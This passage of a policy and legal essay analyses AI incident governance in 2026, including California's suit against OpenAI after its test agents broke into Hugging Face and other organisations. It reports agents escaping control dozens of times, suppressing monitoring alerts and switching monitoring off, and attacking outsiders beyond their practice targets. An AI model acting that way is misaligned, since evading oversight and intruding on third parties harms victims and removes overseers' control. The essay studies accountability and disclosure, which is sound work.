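Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the reviewers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register would help a board avoid a firm with a bad record, but wouldn't oblige a developer to have an audit. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. That protection would have given developers a stronger reason to seek review, but also a reason to prefer a lenient reviewer, so the scheme would have depended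 on how readily the attorney general withdrew a designation.

### Who should hire the investigator?

In July OpenAI's executives needed an outside investigation of an attack that had happened partly because somebody in their own organisation let testing resume on 7 July. The seven questions for METR and Redwood all concerned the models and the test, and none covered who approved the restart or what evidence that person had. Nothing suggests that anyone left this out to protect a colleague, and METR specialises in how agents behave. But an investigator working for the board's safety committee would have had an obvious reason to ask about the approval.

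Financial audit offers a model for outside investigations. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a company listed in the United States has had to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. Executives prepare the accounts, so they shouldn't choose who audits those accounts. The same reasoning applies to an investigation of how executives managed a test. The White House Accord already follows part of this model by having the board's committee receive the external auditor's reports.

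Outside safety evaluations differ from financial audits in several ways. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules that somebody else wrote, but Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A board committee would therefore have to write the questions itself, and part-time directors without staff would probably ask management to draft them.

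There are also too few investigators. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organization struggles to hire enough researchers. An audit committee that dislikes its accountants can hire another large firm, but a committee that fell out with METR might find no comparable replacement for months.

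Management controls the evidence no matter who hires the outside investigators. The METR and Redwood team couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask its researchers for data. A board committee can improve on this by ordering the company to hand over what investigators request and asking for a list of every refusal. Investigators will still depend on the company, because only its engineers know where some of the records are.

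The most serious difference is whose interests the committee protects. An audit committee works on behalf of shareholders, who rely on the audited accounts. When an AI agent breaks into an outsider's computers, the victim has no representative on the committee, and directors may want to suppress an embarrassing report as much as executives do. If a financial auditor reports to the board that executives have failed to deal with a serious illegal act, the board must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day. If it doesn't, the auditor must tell the Commission or resign. An AI investigator has no such duty, and a confidentiality clause may forbid this kind of disclosure.

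A contract could supply part of this by letting the investigator tell an affected party about an intrusion if the committee has not done so within, say, three days of learning of it. Executives would dislike the clause, but the investigator would rarely need to use it, because a committee that knows the investigator can disclose an intrusion will usually do so first.

Speed is the best argument for letting management hire the investigator. Evidence disappears, and a committee that starts looking for an investigator after an attack may lose weeks. Staff may also talk more openly to researchers invited by their own managers than to people they regard as inspectors. The committee can avoid the delay by agreeing terms with an investigator in advance, including access, publication and a daily rate. At OpenAI, the agreement with California would probably allow the committee to have the company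 pay. The loss of openness is harder to avoid, and may be worth accepting only for serious incidents.

Management can reasonably keep commissioning ordinary model tests, provided the committee sees the unedited results. For an incident at the highest escalation level, the committee should appoint the investigator, approve the questions and receive the full report at the same time as the chief executive. It should also add at least one question about the company's own decisions, which in July would have been who let the tests resume and on what evidence.

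## Whether legal liability discourages disclosure

A safety committee that receives an investigator's full report will soon hear from the company's lawyers, some of whom would have preferred a shorter one. Their caution is the basis of a common argument that liability makes the industry less safe:

1. A candid incident report records what a company knew and when it knew it.
2. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can use that record against the company.
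3. Lawyers therefore advise the company to say less.
4. Other developers, evaluators and potential victims therefore learn less.

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is a good test of whether liability discourages disclosure, because OpenAI had published a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack less than three months earlier.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company it controls. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains two claims:

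- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its tests were secure and closely watched, while it broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
- **Public nuisance.** This is a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people, such as fouling a river. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society.

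Both claims rely on the allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately left off the protections it puts on released models, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped.

Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also cites two of OpenAI's own publications. One, from early October, disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The other, a research report from a month later, found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

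OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about, and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

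Bonta wants court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models and make it give up any profits from the disputed practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements as violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, under the same law and a related one on false advertising.

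OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the notices to affected organisations and the stronger safeguards. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI also denies stonewalling. The company says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe.

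### Other official and private actions

In August, 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI over the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement describes the experimental model as released, although OpenAI was only testing it. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month, and his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that his office was also examining Anthropic.

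The suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups goes much further than California's because it asks a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. To sue under the unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and these groups say they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as such a loss in a doctors' association's case against an insurer. The groups may therefore meet this requirement, but freezing the research of five companies is a lot to ask of one trial judge.

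| Action | Subject | State in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, August | The Hugging Face attack; preservation of records | A demand, with no announced result |
| California subpoena, September | Incidents involving OpenAI's models | Bonta called the answers inadequate and sued |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | The whole industry | Open; Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years |
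| Public Citizen and others, 12 November | Development of new models at five companies | Filed, with no ruling |
| California's suit, 16 November | OpenAI's testing and its public statements | Filed, with no ruling |

Many other suits against OpenAI concern harm to people who used ChatGPT. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new ones from states and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. Some could still affect research. Florida, which sued in June, has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The judge had not ruled by mid-November.

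### How the argument fares against 2026

OpenAI's technical report records what the company knew, including the dates when responders described the problem and when testing resumed. Those facts were already in logs and messages that a court can order the company to hand over, so the report mostly saves a plaintiff time and helps them decide what to request.

A detailed report can also help the defence. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own security tool flagged the agents' use of accounts on 19 July, and responders found the Hugging Face passwords the next day. OpenAI can now cite this dated public account to dispute the allegation.

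The plaintiffs in both San Francisco suits use companies' own statements against them, but admissions aren't the only statements that create legal risk. Bonta's deception claim depends on OpenAI's assurances that its tests were safe, and he uses the later admissions to show that those assurances were false. A lawyer who read the complaint carefully would cut the promises made before an incident rather than the account written after it. Saying little doesn't remove the legal risk either, because Bonta also complains about OpenAI's "lack of transparency". A listed company can't simply drop its warnings to investors. The Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's amended share prospectus on the scale of harm an AI catastrophe could cause, a warning that securities law gave Anthropic good reason to include.

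Evidence from 2026 gives the least support to the claim that lawyers make companies say less. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that on 16 September, while Bonta's investigation was under way, OpenAI published an incident disclosure framework in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". In October, after receiving his subpoena, it disclosed that agents could disable monitoring. Anthropic also published reports that autumn. However, these companies were under heavy public pressure, and there is no way to measure how much lawyers removed. Most of the disclosures also came before California sued, so reports written in 2027 will be a better test.

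Ordinary data breaches give more reason for concern. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports or recommending improvements, to keep them out of court. Lawyers for AI developers may well do the same. If so, liability would do little to hide that an intrusion had happened, but it would leave less on record about what caused it and how it was fixed, which is what other developers most need to know.

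Developers did learn from one another in 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Litigation can also reveal facts. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. But discovery is slow, and a settlement can end it early.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

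If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's systems, prosecutors would have turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its main offences are intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and knowingly sending harmful code with intent to cause damage. California's equivalent requires a person to have acted knowingly. A company's intent is normally that of the people who act for it, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents pursued goals of a kind, but the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit a crime.

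OpenAI instructed its agents to hack practice targets. A prosecutor could cite that instruction, but it was not an instruction to hack other companies. The decision to continue after 27 June is harder to defend, because responders knew by then that agents were misusing the package service. Continuing might amount to recklessness, which is still not an intention to enter another company's computers. This conclusion would change if staff saw agents attacking a particular outsider and deliberately let them go on.

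California bars defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including intent where the law requires it. Victims who sue under the federal computer-crime statute face the same difficulty.

### Laws that don't require intent

Negligence fits better. The victim must show that the developer owed it a duty of reasonable care and caused damage by failing to take that care. OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" in July, which suggests it may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Bonta replies that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Bonta has the stronger argument, because courts generally ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact route. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered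 the public*, OpenAI has also called the attack a "warning shot", a description that would matter more in a suit over the next incident than in a suit over this attack.

OpenAI's point that every major developer has the same problem would count somewhat in its favour in a negligence case, because courts consider what is usual in an industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes testimony to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

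Victims who lost only money would find it harder to recover damages, because California courts often refuse negligence claims when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A company that spent $2 million investigating an intrusion and replacing passwords would have to argue that the agents had damaged its data or systems, or that an exception applied.

Public nuisance doesn't require a plan to break in either. A California appeals court applied it in 2017 to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. But the harm must be public, and an attack on Hugging Face is mainly a private injury, so Bonta has to show that the testing endangered internet users generally. Several intrusions at different organisations make that easier to argue than one did.

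A consumer law claim depends on whether the company's statements were likely to deceive, so it suits a case against a developer that promised close monitoring and didn't provide it. It is less useful to the victims. Services Australia's loss didn't depend on anything OpenAI had told its customers, and a private plaintiff can't win damages under the unfair competition law, only a court order and the return of money or property.

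### The company's liability and the directors'

California has sued two organisations and 100 unnamed "Does", a placeholder that lets a plaintiff add parties later. It has not named any director. The organisations would pay any penalty, and shareholders who wanted directors to repay it would have to bring a separate suit and prove that the directors breached their duty of oversight.

Plaintiffs can sue executives as well as their companies. Florida sued both OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, and ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, gross negligence and strict liability among the suit's ten counts. The case is about ChatGPT's users, so it offers little evidence about who would be held liable for a failed safety test.

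Outsiders can occasionally sue directors too. Directors aren't liable for a company's wrongs merely because they sit on its board, but they can be liable for their own. In 1986 California's Supreme Court let a woman sue the directors of her housing association, who had ordered her to disconnect outdoor lights she had installed after a burglary. An intruder attacked her while the lights were off. By analogy, a director who knew that a test environment was open to the internet and voted to keep using it would be at greater risk of liability than one who had asked for it to be closed.

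Lawyers who advise silence have to consider that concealing a failure can put an individual in more legal danger than the failure itself. After hackers took data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements while the FTC was investigating Uber's security. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and hiding a crime, and he received probation. He was not prosecuted for the breach itself.

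### Safe harbours, confidentiality and privilege

Legislators can protect candour in several ways without abolishing liability. One is a safe harbour, which limits the penalties for a company that comes forward or the use that others can make of its report. GovAI recommends trying this for early reports. The 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure contains a carefully drafted safe harbour. Plaintiffs can't use a company's report to the government, or any document created solely to prepare it, as evidence, and regulators can't base enforcement on information they obtained only from the report. Emails, logs and other ordinary records remain available to courts. The law protects companies under attack, so it wouldn't cover a developer whose AI agent carried out the attack, but legislators could copy its terms.

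Confidential reporting, which California already uses for critical safety incidents, lets an authority act on a report that the public can't see. Other developers learn from the incident only if the authority shares the lessons without names. There are so few frontier developers that readers may still guess which one filed the report.

Companies can create the third protection, legal privilege, for themselves. Lawyers' confidential advice is privileged, and so is much of what employees tell them to get it. American courts also shield many documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a breach affecting about 100 million Americans. A lawyer had been involved in the investigation, but the bank had hired the firm under an existing contract, would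 probably have wanted such a report anyway, and had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators.

Privilege has a cost inside the company as well, since it also keeps findings from embedded evaluators such as METR's at Anthropic.

### What aviation actually protects

People who want safe harbours for AI often cite aviation, where the protection is narrower than they tend to suggest. Pilots and other staff can report a mistake to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend a licence if these conditions hold:

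- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

This scheme protects individuals, so it is a better model for an engineer who notices an open connection than for OpenAI. The FAA has a separate programme for companies. An airline can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation immediately after detecting it, before the FAA finds out some other way. It must also stop the violation at once and agree on a full repair, and the violation must not raise doubts about the airline's fitness to operate.

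Few of the year's incidents would clearly have qualified. OpenAI took about 26 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so that disclosure wasn't immediate. It identified itself quickly in the Hugging Face case, but a regulator could doubt that the attack was inadvertent, because responders had recognised the problem in June and let the test run. Anthropic has a better claim for its first three intrusions, because it stopped its tests and contacted the affected organisations within days.

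Aviation also treats accidents separately from errors. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. Injured passengers and bereaved families can still sue the airline or the manufacturer.

### Does protection reward carelessness?

Victims have good reason to distrust immunity for developers that report incidents. A developer that skimps on containment could report each intrusion promptly, receive immunity and change nothing, while the organisation it broke into paid for the repairs. Companies would also have a motive to put every embarrassing fact into a protected report.

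The objection is right about immunity for the harm itself, but a law can protect only the report. The developer would still owe the victim compensation, and the victim could prove its case from logs and witnesses. A victim that is a small organisation may have no useful logs of its own, so the law should protect the report only if the developer preserves its records and gives the victim the relevant ones. The protection should also lapse if the developer repeats a failure it has already reported.

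Suppose an intrusion will cost a developer $3 million in compensation and $2 million in penalties if it becomes known, and outsiders have a one in four chance of discovering it.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Safe harbour removes the penalties for those who report | $3 million | $1.25 million |
| Extra $10 million penalty for concealment | $5 million | $3.75 million |
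| Both | $3 million | $3.75 million |

Only the last rule makes reporting cheaper than staying silent, and it does so without reducing the victim's compensation. The figures are invented, and a company might report under any of these rules for ethical reasons or because its employees might talk. But a safe harbour alone would often be too weak, because a company's largest saving from silence is the compensation that victims never claim.

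### What to settle before an incident

Legislators may take years to make such rules, so boards have to decide for themselves how much their lawyers can withhold. Boards can settle four matters much more easily before anyone fears a lawsuit.

To preserve evidence, a named person outside the testing team should be able to suspend all routine deletion at once. If OpenAI had kept network logs for only 90 days, it would have lost the first records of the Hugging Face attack on 9 October, shortly after California's subpoena. The order to suspend deletion should cover prompts, configurations, staff messages and an encrypted copy of the model. Investigators also need a secure way to run that copy, which METR and Redwood did not have for OpenAI's research model.

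The safety committee should control the inquiry into what happened and what needs repair, and the company should assume that a court will read the result. Lawyers can run a separate, privileged inquiry into the company's legal position, with their own experts if necessary, but they shouldn't be able to stop the committee's investigators from recording a cause or recommending a repair.

The board should list the facts that the company will publish even if its lawyers object: what the agent did, the exact model involved, when staff first suspected a problem, which safeguard failed and whether staff have tested the repair. Lawyers can fairly remove guesses and legal labels such as "We were reckless", which is a conclusion for a court. Other developers can learn much more from a fact such as "Responders saw agents misusing the package service on 27 June, and the test continued". Lawyers should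 be able to withhold a listed fact only with the committee chair's consent and only until a set date.

Directors' insurance covers claims against directors and officers, but little of what the company owes to people harmed by its AI agent. Cyber policies are mostly written for companies that are the victims of attacks. Some also cover attacks that pass through the company's computers, but an insurer may dispute a claim if the attacker was the company's own model. Since January 2026, insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The board should have a broker check how the company's policies would apply to a real case, such as the Hugging Face attack, and get the insurer's answer in writing.

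Insurance can't cover every cost. California doesn't allow it to pay fines, penalties or restitution in an unfair competition suit by the attorney general, so OpenAI will probably have to pay any it owes itself. Many liability policies also forbid the company to admit fault without the insurer's consent. A developer should get its insurer to agree in advance that a factual warning to an affected party doesn't count as an admission. Otherwise its staff might need the insurer's consent before warning the Australian government.
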